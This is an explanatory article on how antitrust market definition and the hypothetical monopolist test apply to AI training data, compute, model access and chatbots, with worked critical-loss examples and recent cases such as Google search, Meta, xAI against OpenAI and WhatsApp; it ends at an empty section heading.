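# How antitrust market definition applies to training data, compute and frontier AI models

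## What market definition is for and how AI models are produced and sold

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, limits how firms can escape competition. It bans price-fixing, stops some mergers and keeps powerful firms from shutting out weaker ones. Most cases depend on knowing which products compete with one another, and where. Authorities or courts settle this in a step called market definition. The result is the relevant market, the set of products and places within which they then judge competition.

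Market definition is harder for artificial intelligence than for most goods. A company that offers a large AI model has collected or bought text, obtained computing power and trained the model, and it may also offer the finished product, which many people use for free. Some companies sell what they produce at one of these stages but keep what they produce at another for their own use. Anyone arguing that a developer dominates "AI", or that a deal for training data harms its rivals, first needs to specify which of these activities they mean and what customers could use instead.

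### Who could switch, and to what

Suppose two dairies that both make mozzarella want to merge. They may compete only with other mozzarella makers, or with everyone who sells cheese. If mozzarella became more expensive, a shopper planning a pizza might accept another cheese that melts well, but not ricotta. If enough shoppers would switch, the other melting cheese limits the price of mozzarella and belongs in the same relevant market. This holds even if some loyal customers would pay almost anything for mozzarella, as long as the dairies cannot identify them and charge them more. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) calls this switching, or demand substitution, the "most effective and immediate disciplinary force" on a supplier.

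Suppliers may also switch products when prices rise. The Commission widens a market on this ground only where most or all suppliers could switch in the short term at trivial extra cost, and would want to. When the cheese groups Lactalis and Nuova Castelli merged, it found that mozzarella producers could not start making ricotta quickly or without significant cost, and that ricotta producers could not easily move into mascarpone. In stainless steel, buyers could not use one grade in place of another, but mills could change grades on the same equipment within a short time, so the Commission put all the grades in one market.

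When US agencies define a market, they consider only customers' willingness to switch, under the Department of Justice's *Market Definition* (section 4.3 of the 2023 Merger Guidelines). They consider suppliers' possible responses later, when they study entry by new firms and calculate market shares. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also starts from customers, but under its *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026), it may combine several narrow markets if firms routinely shift the same production assets among the products and the same firms compete for each under the same conditions.

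The difference could matter for computing power. A cloud company may be able to rent the same chips to one customer for training a model and to another for running one. European and British officials might treat that as a reason to place both uses in a single market. American officials would first define the market from the customers' side, then account for chips that could be switched between uses. All three might still reach the same conclusion about the case, but their market share figures could differ considerably.

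Every relevant market also has a geographic scope. Distance limits that scope for cheese, but for software that customers use over the internet, the limits are more likely to be language, regulation, trade barriers and familiarity.

### The hypothetical monopolist test

Economists use a thought experiment to make "enough shoppers" more precise. The analyst starts with a candidate market, such as all mozzarella, and imagines that one profit-seeking firm is its only seller, now and in future, while the terms on which everything else sells stay constant. The candidate is a relevant market if that firm would gain from a small but significant and lasting increase in the price of at least one mozzarella. If so many customers would leave that the increase would be unprofitable, the analyst adds the product they would most readily turn to and repeats the test.

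This is the hypothetical monopolist test, and the price rise in it is called a SSNIP, a small but significant and non-transitory increase in price. The European Commission normally uses a rise of 5 to 10%. The American agencies often use 5%, though they may choose more or less. The critical loss is the number of sales the hypothetical monopolist can lose before the price rise becomes unprofitable, and it depends on how much profit the firm makes on each sale.

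A set of products can pass the hypothetical monopolist test even if it leaves out some good substitutes, so a narrow market and a broader one that contains it can both be valid. The US Department of Justice can therefore challenge a merger that harms competition in either. Where sellers set prices for each customer individually, as in negotiated contracts, a market may be as narrow as a single customer. The European Commission may leave the exact boundary open if its conclusion would be the same under every plausible definition.

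The price version of the test is hard to apply to free products, including free chatbots, because a 5% increase in a price of zero is still zero. The 2023 American guidelines allow the test to use any significant worsening of terms instead, including lower quality, worse service or less innovation. Similarly, in its Google Android case, the European Commission considered whether phone makers, users and app developers would leave Android's app stores if the stores' quality fell slightly. The EU's General Court accepted this approach in 2022 and did not require a precise measure of the fall in quality. The CMA adds that a price of zero can be too high if stronger competition would have led firms to pay customers for their data.

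The test can also mislead when the firm under investigation is already powerful. Any profit-seeking firm will have raised its price to the point where a further rise would reduce its profit. At that price, customers seem ready to switch even to poor substitutes, which makes the market look wide and the firm weak. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court placed du Pont's cellophane in a market with other wrapping materials. Merger cases are mostly about a change in power, so the test usually starts from today's price. In a case about power that a firm already has, the Commission may start from the price that stronger competition would have produced, or rely on other evidence. That price is hard to estimate for a leading AI developer because its costs are largely private and few rivals are closely comparable.

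The test also applies to buyers. If the concern is that a few AI developers can pay publishers too little for their archives, the analyst imagines a single buyer and considers whether it could profitably cut the price it pays. The answer depends on where else the publishers could sell.

Authorities seldom run the test with real numbers. The Commission says that in most cases it serves only as a framework for reading the evidence, such as past switching, the cost of switching and the views of people in the industry. The American agencies treat the test as one of several tools. They may also identify a market from direct evidence of competition between the merging firms or of market power, or from practical signs such as distinct prices and specialised sellers. One objection is that this approach demotes the test and may weaken the government's cases against mergers of rivals. The test ties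 the market's boundary to market power, and some of the practical signs have little to do with market power.

### What depends on the boundary

Lawyers fight over market definition because it can greatly change a firm's market share. A firm with sales of €60 million has a 60% share of a market worth €100 million. If the authority widens the market to include another €300 million of rival products, the share drops to 15%, though nothing about the firm or its customers has changed.

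A high share is evidence of market power, the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level or quality below it. EU and UK law call this power dominance when it is substantial and lasting, and the nearest American term is monopoly power. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little. American courts still work roughly within that range. The EU's Court of Justice set a lower bar in *AKZO* in 1991, when it held that a 50% share is evidence of dominance unless the circumstances are exceptional. Under the narrow definition, the firm with €60 million in sales would therefore probably be dominant under EU law, while its monopoly power under American law would be arguable. Under the wide definition, it would face little risk of either finding. Holding such power is lawful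 in itself. EU and UK law prohibit abusing it, and American law prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means.

In merger cases, American agencies and courts presume harm once the merged firm's share, or the market's overall concentration, passes a set level. The CMA applies no such thresholds. It also expects to put less weight on market definition than it once did, because evidence on how closely two firms compete is usually more informative than a strict division between products inside and outside the market. It prefers to place rivals on a scale from strong to weak. That approach suits AI models, which differ in price, speed and ability, but it gives companies less certainty about how a merger will be judged. Even where shares are high, authorities also consider barriers to entry, economies of scale and access to important inputs.

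### The rules in three jurisdictions

The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom each have separate rules for agreements between firms, the conduct of a single powerful firm, and mergers.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements that restrict competition | Sherman Act, section 1 | Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on its functioning | Competition Act 1998, Chapter I |
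| Conduct of one powerful firm | Sherman Act, section 2 | Article 102 of the same treaty | Competition Act 1998, Chapter II |
| Mergers | Clayton Act, section 7 | Merger Regulation | Enterprise Act 2002 |

Not every case requires a relevant market to be defined. The Commission usually does not define one in cartel cases, since the only purpose of an agreement to fix prices is to restrict competition. It generally defines one to establish dominance, and regularly does so in merger cases. The CMA has to identify a market whenever it finds that a merger would substantially lessen competition, because the statute requires the finding to be "within any market or markets in the United Kingdom".

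Statutes leave the method of market definition open, and authorities explain theirs in guidelines. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, issued the current Merger Guidelines in 2023 under President Biden. Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the heads of both agencies under President Trump told staff to keep using them for the sake of continuity. Many had expected the new administration to drop them. The guidelines were still in use in January 2026, when *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reported an FTC lawyer's view that they help the agency with AI mergers because the field is so volatile. They do not bind judges, and Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) said it was too early to tell how much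 they would change the way courts analyse mergers.

In Europe the 2024 Notice covers market definition for all three kinds of case. The Commission has since rewritten its separate guidance on how to judge a merger once the market is defined. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the new text, adopted in December 2026, replaces guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and applies to mergers that firms notify after 1 January 2027. It does not replace the 2024 Notice. Britain's merger guidelines are dated 3 September 2026, but the CMA's *Merger assessment guidelines* web page shows that only the section on efficiencies, the benefits that firms claim for a merger, is new, and the chapter on markets is unchanged.

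### From data to applications

The AI supply chain begins with data. Developers gather public web pages with automated crawlers, license archives from publishers and online platforms, pay people to write and grade examples, and generate more text with existing models. They measure this data in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

Training also takes computing power. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips and sells them to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent them out by the hour or under long contracts. Some developers build their own data centres instead. Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

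The developer trains a model by running the data through these chips and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The result is a foundation model, which customers can adapt to many uses. Foundation models at or near the highest capability of their time are called frontier models. Developers rarely sell training as a service; they train their own models and supply those to customers.

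AI models reach customers in two ways. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the parameters and run them. A closed-weight model stays with its owner and any hosts the owner licenses, and customers send it requests over the internet. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it is usually priced per million tokens. Any company with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, subject to its licence, so several hosts may compete to sell the same model, whereas the owner of a closed-weight model decides who may sell it. Routing services such as OpenRouter sit between customers and hosts. They give a customer one account for many models and pass each request to a model and a host. The final layer is applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service tools, whose makers may buy tokens from a developer that also sells a competing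 application.

Google is active along most of this chain. It holds data from its own services, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models, sells access to them and builds them into its search engine and office software. It also rents its chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. Meta, by contrast, trained its Llama models for its own apps and let others download the weights, so independent hosts earned money from running Llama while Meta sold little access to it directly.

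At each of these levels, it is hard to decide how to treat output that a firm keeps for itself. A developer that uses half of its computing power to run its own chatbot is not offering that half to firms that want to buy tokens, though it might if prices rose. The CMA faces a related problem when a customer responds to a merger by making the product itself, and it considers whether the new supply would be open to the whole market or only to that customer, since other buyers may still pay more. By that reasoning, a developer that designs its own chips has protected itself against a rise in Nvidia's prices, but a start-up that must rent chips gains nothing unless the developer rents some out.

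The European Commission notes that relevant markets differ at different levels of the supply chain. Businesses use the word "market" far more loosely than competition lawyers do. A company said to lead "the AI market" may have the most chatbot users but sell few tokens to other firms, or it may supply most of the chips but offer no popular chatbot.

Even at a single level, the market definition can depend on whose product the analyst starts from. In one Austrian merger, the Commission started from mobile data services and found that fixed internet connections were only a limited substitute. In another, it considered home internet access and put fixed and mobile connections in the same market. Substitution between AI models may well be similarly one-sided. A customer that sorts short emails with a small, cheap model could switch to a frontier model if the small one became worse or more expensive.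 But a customer that needs a frontier model for difficult programming might have no use for the small one at any price.

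## Choosing a candidate market for AI models

The hypothetical monopolist test starts with a candidate product, which the analyst chooses based on the alleged harm. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the access that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had to its Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. If Windsurf had sued, the alleged harm would have been to companies that build coding tools on other firms' models, so a sensible first candidate would have been access to frontier models for coding. Windsurf's response would have helped to test that candidate. The company cut the price of using Google's Gemini models and let users connect their own Claude accounts, so Gemini was apparently a good substitute for some users but not for others.

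The first candidate market depends on the complaint. If a phone maker builds one chatbot into its operating system and keeps others out, the analyst starts with consumer chatbots. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is inquiring into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models. In that case, the first candidate might be the distribution of models for download.

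### Downloading a model or buying inference

A company that wants to use an open-weight model can run it itself or pay a host for inference. Thomas (2026) begins his discussion of market definition with this choice in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*.

The download is often free, so the useful comparison is between the host's bill and the full cost of running the model, including chips, electricity and engineers. A company with heavy, steady demand may save money by running the model itself, while one that sends a few thousand requests a day would leave its chips idle most of the time. Some customers would refuse one of the options at almost any price. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers cannot easily send them to a host, and a start-up without spare engineers will not want to run its own servers. A company that runs its own model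 can switch to buying inference within days, but switching the other way may take months.

The best evidence would be how large customers responded when hosts changed their prices. If enough of them would switch to self-hosting after a 5 to 10% price rise, self-hosting belongs in the market, even though most small customers could never do so. If hosts can identify customers who cannot switch and charge them more, those customers may form a separate market.

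Including downloads makes shares harder to calculate. A company may download a model once and answer millions of requests with it, or never run it at all. Thomas examines revenue, token volume, downloads and web traffic, and finds that comparable figures for the whole market are hard to obtain. Where authorities cannot measure shares, he argues, drawing the boundary, calculating shares and judging market power merge into a single analysis of competitive effects. He also wants more research, especially surveys. His approach suits the patchy evidence authorities have, but it gives companies little guidance for planning, and a British merger decision would still have to identify a market.

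### Developer access, chatbots and agents

OpenAI sells software companies access to its models by the token and offers the public ChatGPT, free or for a monthly fee. If the subscription became slightly more expensive, a subscriber would be unlikely to open a developer account and write a chat program. A company whose customer-service software sends a million requests a day could not switch to ChatGPT, because its staff would have to enter each request by hand. The analysis therefore starts with the two products in separate candidate markets, even when both use the same model.

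Chatbot subscriptions and token sales still affect each other. If every large chatbot maker raised its subscription price, some subscribers could switch to independent applications that buy tokens. An analyst would want to know how many subscribers such applications have attracted in the past, and whether the model developers could prevent this switching by charging more for tokens.

Newer products do more than answer questions, which makes the consumer side harder to define. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, surveys AI agents, which can plan and carry out several tasks with some independence. It places agents downstream of models, since a company needs access to a model, good data and enough inference capacity to offer an agent. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market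 for agents in May 2026. Because the opinion describes a sector rather than deciding a case, that figure is only a starting point for market definition.

An agent's rivals also depend on the task. For shopping, the French authority counts online retailers that build their own agents among the competitors. A person who wants an agent to draft emails would have no use for a retailer's shopping assistant. The authority also notes that some agents are becoming platforms that let users reach other companies' services without leaving the agent. For a shop that wants to reach those users, search engines and online marketplaces may be more realistic alternatives than other agents.

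### Chatbots and search engines

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search services in the United States, where it handled about 90% of queries. Google had argued that generative AI was a new source of competition. Mehta thought it might transform search one day, but found that it had not yet replaced the basic work of a search engine or removed the need for large amounts of user data. The trial took place in late 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old. When Mehta set the remedies in September 2025, chatbots had become important enough that he included them.

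Chatbots replace search engines better for some purposes than for others. Someone who wants a tax rule explained may use either, but someone looking for a bank's login page probably wants a search engine. The analyst needs to know whether people search less after they start using a chatbot, and which kinds of search they do less often. During the remedies hearings, the Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total number of queries was still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both claims could be true if chatbots replaced some searches while people searched more for other things.

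Goehsl (2026), in *What if disruption really happens*, argues that newcomers with AI products often create new demand, so a newcomer and an established firm may both survive in separate parts of the market. Goehsl suggests deciding whether the newcomer has its own market by asking whether it has a feature that others cannot duplicate, serves new demand or a distinct group of users, and has new technical capabilities. The answers conflict for chatbots. Chatbots write letters and computer code, which people never asked of a search engine, but Google has copied one of their main features by putting generated answers above its search results.

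### Frontier models and cheaper ones

A frontier developer accused of dominance will probably argue that any capable model competes with its own. Frank Nagle and his co-author Yue found some support for this when they compared open and closed models on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and users' votes. MIT Sloan reports that open models averaged 89.6% of the performance of closed ones and usually caught up within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

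These figures do not settle where the market boundary lies. An average of 89.6% could hide complete failure on the difficult tasks for which customers pay frontier prices. By the time an open model catches up with a particular closed one, the closed developer may also have released something better. A customer who always needs the best available model would then never find the open one good enough, however quickly it caught up with older closed models.

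Nagle and Yue also calculated that customers of the routing service OpenRouter could cut their costs by more than 70% if they switched to open models that scored higher on benchmarks. If so, many customers were paying more for models that scored lower. They may have been slow to notice, or may have valued things that benchmarks miss, such as reliability. Either way, similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that customers would switch between models.

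Actual switching is better evidence. On Vercel's gateway, which like OpenRouter passes requests to many models, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 28.4% on 24 June 2026 to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. In June only about one in eight of Vercel's business customers used an open-weight model in production, so a few heavy users may have accounted for much of the traffic. Constellation Research warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Lisk (2026), who studied how OpenRouter users substitute between models, likewise limits his conclusions to that service, where switching is unusually easy. An analyst would need to know whether customers moved this work from frontier models to cheaper ones, and for which tasks. The next stage of the test examines how customers respond to prices.

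### General use or a single task

Most frontier models can write code, translate and summarise documents. For a company that wants only one of these functions, a general model may compete with specialised software. US courts sometimes group products that are not substitutes into a "cluster market" when the same firms sell them under similar competitive conditions. In 1963, for example, the Supreme Court treated the services of commercial banks as a cluster, although a savings account is not a substitute for a business loan. An analyst could group the uses of a general model in the same way if the same developers led in all of them by similar margins.

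Grouping tasks in a cluster market would be a mistake if one developer were far ahead in coding and ordinary elsewhere, because the cluster would hide its strength in coding. The analyst would then test coding separately. A coding market is easier to defend if the developer can charge programmers more than other customers. Per-token prices are usually the same for code and other text, but several developers sell coding tools by separate subscription and can price them separately.

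### Worldwide or regional

Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the FTC, called AI "a fundamentally global market". In *Antitrust and AI* (2025), she pointed out that developers train models on data from around the world, and that a model built by French engineers can answer a question in Arabic. This is a good reason to expect wide markets, but it does not mean that every customer can choose every model.

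China requires companies to clear public chatbots with the authorities, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, and governments including Australia's have banned it from official devices. The market for a given product might therefore be worldwide except for China, or smaller. The European Commission considered a similar market when Siemens and Alstom tried to merge their rail businesses. That market covered very fast trains worldwide except in China, Japan and South Korea, where foreign suppliers could hardly compete.

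These limits affect chatbots more than open weights. A bank that would never send its data to DeepSeek's own service might run DeepSeek's model on its own machines or buy inference from an American host. The geographic market may therefore be wider for open weights than for chatbots from the same developer. To test this, an analyst could compare Chinese models' share of use and the prices customers pay across countries, and check how often buyers exclude Chinese models from tenders.

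### The case for wider markets

Holyoak also asked what AI tools compete with, but left the question open. The possibilities she listed included Google's search engine, Adobe Photoshop, therapists, teachers and lawyers. She said enforcers know how to deal with a supplier that shuts out its customers' rivals, but have little experience of a technology that could become an essential input for almost every firm and also compete with it. A model that competes with Photoshop for one customer and with a lawyer for another may belong in several markets at once, each defined by a use, and probably not in a single market that includes both Photoshop and lawyers.

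A more sceptical group of economists and lawyers sees the same variety as a reason for restraint. Writing for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) warn in *ICLE Comments on Generative AI and Competition* against assuming that generative AI services occupy narrow markets in which firms hold great power. They argue that AI is many products with many kinds of customer, and that products without AI may belong in the same markets. They accept that a market can be defined too broadly or too narrowly, but regard excessive enforcement as the greater danger for now.

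Manne and colleagues' point about older products holds where customers could still go back to them, but it weakens as companies reorganise their work around AI. A firm that has stopped hiring junior programmers because agents do their work cannot quickly replace those agents with people if tokens become more expensive. Manne and colleagues wrote in November 2024, so a careful analyst would check whether the alternatives they had in mind are still realistic for the customers in a particular case.

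Dang (2025), in *Derivative Data*, also wants wider markets, but so that antitrust law covers more conduct. He defines derivative data as data that a business gains through its operations and that gives it influence in other markets. A company might collect such data through one service and use it to train a model that competes in another market. Dang thinks a narrow market around the first service would leave out this conduct, and that the relevant market should extend far beyond the product consumers receive.

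However, a wider market usually lowers a firm's share. If an authority put a search engine, a social network and a chatbot in one market because data flows between them, it would also have to include all their competitors, and the firm it was worried about might have only a small share. Users would not treat the three as substitutes either. Dang's concern fits more easily into an analysis with two markets, in which the authority shows that a firm has power in one and that it uses the data it gains there to harm competition in the other.

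### Boundaries in recent disputes

European cases about WhatsApp have that structure. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority opened proceedings over Meta preinstalling its AI assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp. ICLE counts the case among the early disputes over AI built into existing services. Meta then changed WhatsApp's business terms to keep out rival general-purpose chatbots, and in December the Italian authority ordered it to suspend those terms. The European Commission opened its own case that month and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures. Meta later offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a fee.

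The Commission's preliminary view was that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, was probably dominant in consumer communication apps, and that the harm would be to competition among AI assistants. On this theory, Meta AI's popularity does not affect whether Meta is dominant. The dispute over market definition is mainly about messaging, which authorities understand far better than markets for AI.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. In their complaint, *xAI vs Apple and OpenAI* (2025), they propose a market for generative AI chatbots in the United States or, alternatively, worldwide, and put ChatGPT's share of web use at about 80% in both. They distinguish these chatbots from older programs such as ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist with scripted replies in 1966. Generative chatbots, they argue, create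 new content and can follow a sudden change of subject. That describes the technology well, but a court also needs to know what users would switch to if all generative chatbots got worse.

Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement was not exclusive. In November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that their arguments were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage when the court looks at evidence, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update*. He had already put the case on a trial docket beginning on 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025). In September 2026 the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple without disclosing terms but kept those against OpenAI, as The Next Web reported in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (2026). The court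 then ruled that OpenAI could not see the settlement, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The definition of the chatbot market is now central to the case because the remaining claims accuse OpenAI of monopolisation.

ChatGPT subscribers proposed a similar boundary in *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation* (2025), alleging that Microsoft had used its control of OpenAI's computing supply to raise prices in a "Consumer Generative AI Market". Microsoft called their injury indirect and speculative, as Miller reported in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026). The judge has since dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

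*Musk v. OpenAI* did even less to define a market. Musk added antitrust claims in November 2024, including one that OpenAI pressed investors not to fund its rivals, but the trial concerned OpenAI's departure from its charitable mission. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future*, 2026).

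The EU could avoid some of these arguments through its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on large platforms in listed categories of service without first defining a relevant market. The list includes virtual assistants, but The Next Web notes that the Commission has never designated one and that it declined to add AI as a new category in its April 2026 review. The law professor Thibault Schrepel supports leaving AI out. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026) summarises his argument that a fixed category would soon be outdated and that authorities should judge AI cases one by one. Schrepel's study was commissioned by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association for technology companies. Judging cases one by one would require authorities to define markets again, with the delay that involves.

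### An alleged agreement to slow AI

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. If a court accepts that description, it may not need to define a market.

American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal in themselves. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement existed but not that the companies had market power, because courts have learned that such agreements almost always harm competition. The European Commission similarly doesn't have to define a market in most cartel cases. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the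 legal minimum. That agreement restrained technical progress rather than prices, and the subscribers allege the same kind of restraint.

The AI companies could answer that their leaders expressed similar opinions without agreeing on anything. They could also argue that any joint restraint served safety, and ask the court to apply the rule of reason, the American test that weighs a restraint's harms against its benefits. Under that test, plaintiffs usually have to define a market. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. The precedent weakens any claim that competition itself is too dangerous, but it does not make every shared safety standard illegal.

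Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, so they evidently see a risk. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. If it became necessary to define a market, today's chatbots might be the wrong candidate, because the alleged harm is the delay of future models. The analyst would therefore ask who else could develop those models.

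### When the product changes before the judgment

Antitrust cases take years, and a market definition that fits a product when the case is filed may no longer fit when the court rules. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 and proposed a market for "personal social networking", meaning services on which people keep up with friends and family. The proposed market included Snapchat but not TikTok or YouTube. When Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at posts from friends. Most of the rest went to videos and other posts from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offered.

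Boasberg had good evidence that people switched between the apps. They moved to TikTok and YouTube when Meta's apps broke down, and to Meta's apps when TikTok was unavailable. He included TikTok and YouTube in the market and held that Meta had no monopoly. The FTC's original definition may have described the Facebook of an earlier decade fairly well, but Boasberg held that the agency had to prove a current monopoly because it was asking for an order about the future. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

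The technology trade group CCIA stresses in *Two Rulings, One Lesson* (2026) that ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued Google over search in 2020. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, similarly argues on economic grounds that market shares can change abruptly when products are free and users can easily switch services or use several at once (multi-homing). He cites TikTok, DeepSeek and xAI's chatbot, Grok, as newcomers that showed that dominant firms can be vulnerable. xAI, however, complains that Apple and OpenAI kept Grok from reaching the users it needed to grow. A newcomer's arrival shows that entry is possible, but the analyst still has to find out how many customers it took from the leader.

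An outdated market boundary is a smaller risk for xAI than it was for the FTC, because xAI wants damages for past conduct and a jury can consider the chatbots people used at the time. An agency that asks a court to restrain an AI developer's future conduct would have to keep its definition current until trial, perhaps by adding agents and AI-generated search answers that barely existed when it filed the case.

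## Running the price test on access to AI models

Once an analyst has chosen a candidate market, the hypothetical monopolist test compares the share of sales a sole seller would lose by raising its price with the share it could lose before the increase became unprofitable. Researchers have begun to estimate the first share for AI models from public usage data. The second depends on profit margins, which the leading developers mostly keep private.

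### How much the seller can afford to lose

Suppose one firm sells all the tokens in the candidate market for $1 per million, and each million costs it 40 cents to serve. It earns 60 cents per million, a margin of 60%. After a 5% price rise it earns 65 cents on every million it still sells, so it makes as much money as before if it keeps 60/65 of its sales, or 92.3%. The price rise is therefore profitable if the firm loses less than 7.7% of its sales.

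The same reasoning works for any price rise X and margin m, both written as shares of the original price. Profit per unit rises from m to m + X. If the firm loses a share L of its sales, it breaks even when

(m + X)(1 − L) = m, which gives L = X / (X + m).

L is the critical loss. If the sole seller would lose less than L, the price rise is profitable and the candidate market passes the test.

To find the margin, the analyst subtracts only the costs that fall when the firm serves fewer tokens, which include electricity but not the cost of training the model. Chips are harder to classify. A developer that has leased chips for a year saves almost nothing by leaving them idle, so its margin looks very high. If it could use those chips to train its next model instead, serving tokens has an opportunity cost, and the margin is lower.

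A higher margin makes the critical loss smaller, because the firm loses more profit on each lost sale. At a margin of 90%, a 5% price rise becomes unprofitable if the firm loses more than 5.3% of its sales. But a high margin also suggests that the actual loss would be low, because a firm can usually charge far more than its costs only if few customers leave when the price goes up. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. When a firm with one product has set its most profitable price, its margin equals 1/e, where e is the size of the elasticity without its minus sign. This link between high margins and low actual losses weakens an argument companies under investigation sometimes make, that the market must be wide because a small loss would defeat any price rise.

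A second version of the test takes this into account. Imagine several similar products, each sold by a separate firm at its most profitable price. If one firm alone raised its price by X, it would lose a share X/m of its sales. Part of what it lost, a share A, would go to the other products in the candidate market. A is the aggregate diversion ratio. A sole owner of all the products would keep those sales, so if it raised every price by X it would lose only (1 − A)X/m. That is less than the critical loss whenever

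A > X / (X + m).

With a 5% price rise and a 60% margin, the candidate market passes if more than 7.7% of the sales that one product loses would go to others in the group. This threshold is low, so even narrow groups of products can pass. But the shortcut assumes that the products are similar and that each firm already charges its most profitable price, and AI developers may be charging less than that to win customers.

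### An estimate from hosts of the same model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the first detailed estimates of how demand for AI models responds to price. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft, and a third works at both Amazon and Boston University. The team collected prices and usage from the public pages of OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly app developers and often start-ups. They added company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which probably serves more established firms.

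Better models tend to cost more and also sell more, so comparing prices and sales across models makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that sell the same open-weight model. The parameters are identical on every host, so differences in the model's ability cannot explain why one host sells more than another. They left out closed-weight models because their prices hardly vary between hosts.

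Their regression explains how many tokens of each model each host served per day. Besides price, it includes the host's speed, the delay before an answer starts and the length of text the host accepts. It also controls for anything that affected every host of a model on a given day, such as a burst of publicity, and for any lasting advantage a host had in serving that model. The result rests on how a host's sales moved when its price changed relative to the prices of other hosts of the same model.

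The regression used 32,539 daily observations. With a control only for the date, the elasticity was −0.55. It grew in size to −1.08 when the researchers allowed for differences between models, and to −1.11 with the full set of controls. The last figure means that a host that raised its price by 1% sold about 1.11% fewer tokens. The margin of error is wide, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to −1.5. The researchers called their estimates preliminary. In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and its abstract covers prices and turnover among models but does not mention the elasticity.

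### A 5% price rise, worked through

With an elasticity of −1.11, a 5% price rise loses the seller about 5.6% of its sales. At a 60% margin, profit falls only if the seller loses more than 7.7% of sales, so the rise is profitable. At a 90% margin, that threshold is 5.3%, so the rise reduces profit. The rise stops being profitable once the margin exceeds about 85%.

At a 90% margin, the predicted loss of sales is close to the critical loss. If the response compounds as the price rises, as the regression assumes, the loss is 5.3%, almost exactly the critical loss. Given the margin of error, a 5% price rise could plausibly reduce sales by anywhere from 3.4% to 7.7%, and the higher figure would wipe out the gain even at a 60% margin.

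*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates margins on 43 open-weight models that the developer sold itself and at least two other firms also hosted. If the cheapest host charged roughly what the service cost, the developer's margin was typically 73%, though it was 83% for Alibaba and 10% for DeepSeek. At those margins, the critical loss for a 5% price rise would be 5.7% for Alibaba and 33% for DeepSeek. The researchers could not make the same comparison for closed-weight models, because no independent host can sell them more cheaply.

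### Why one host is not a market

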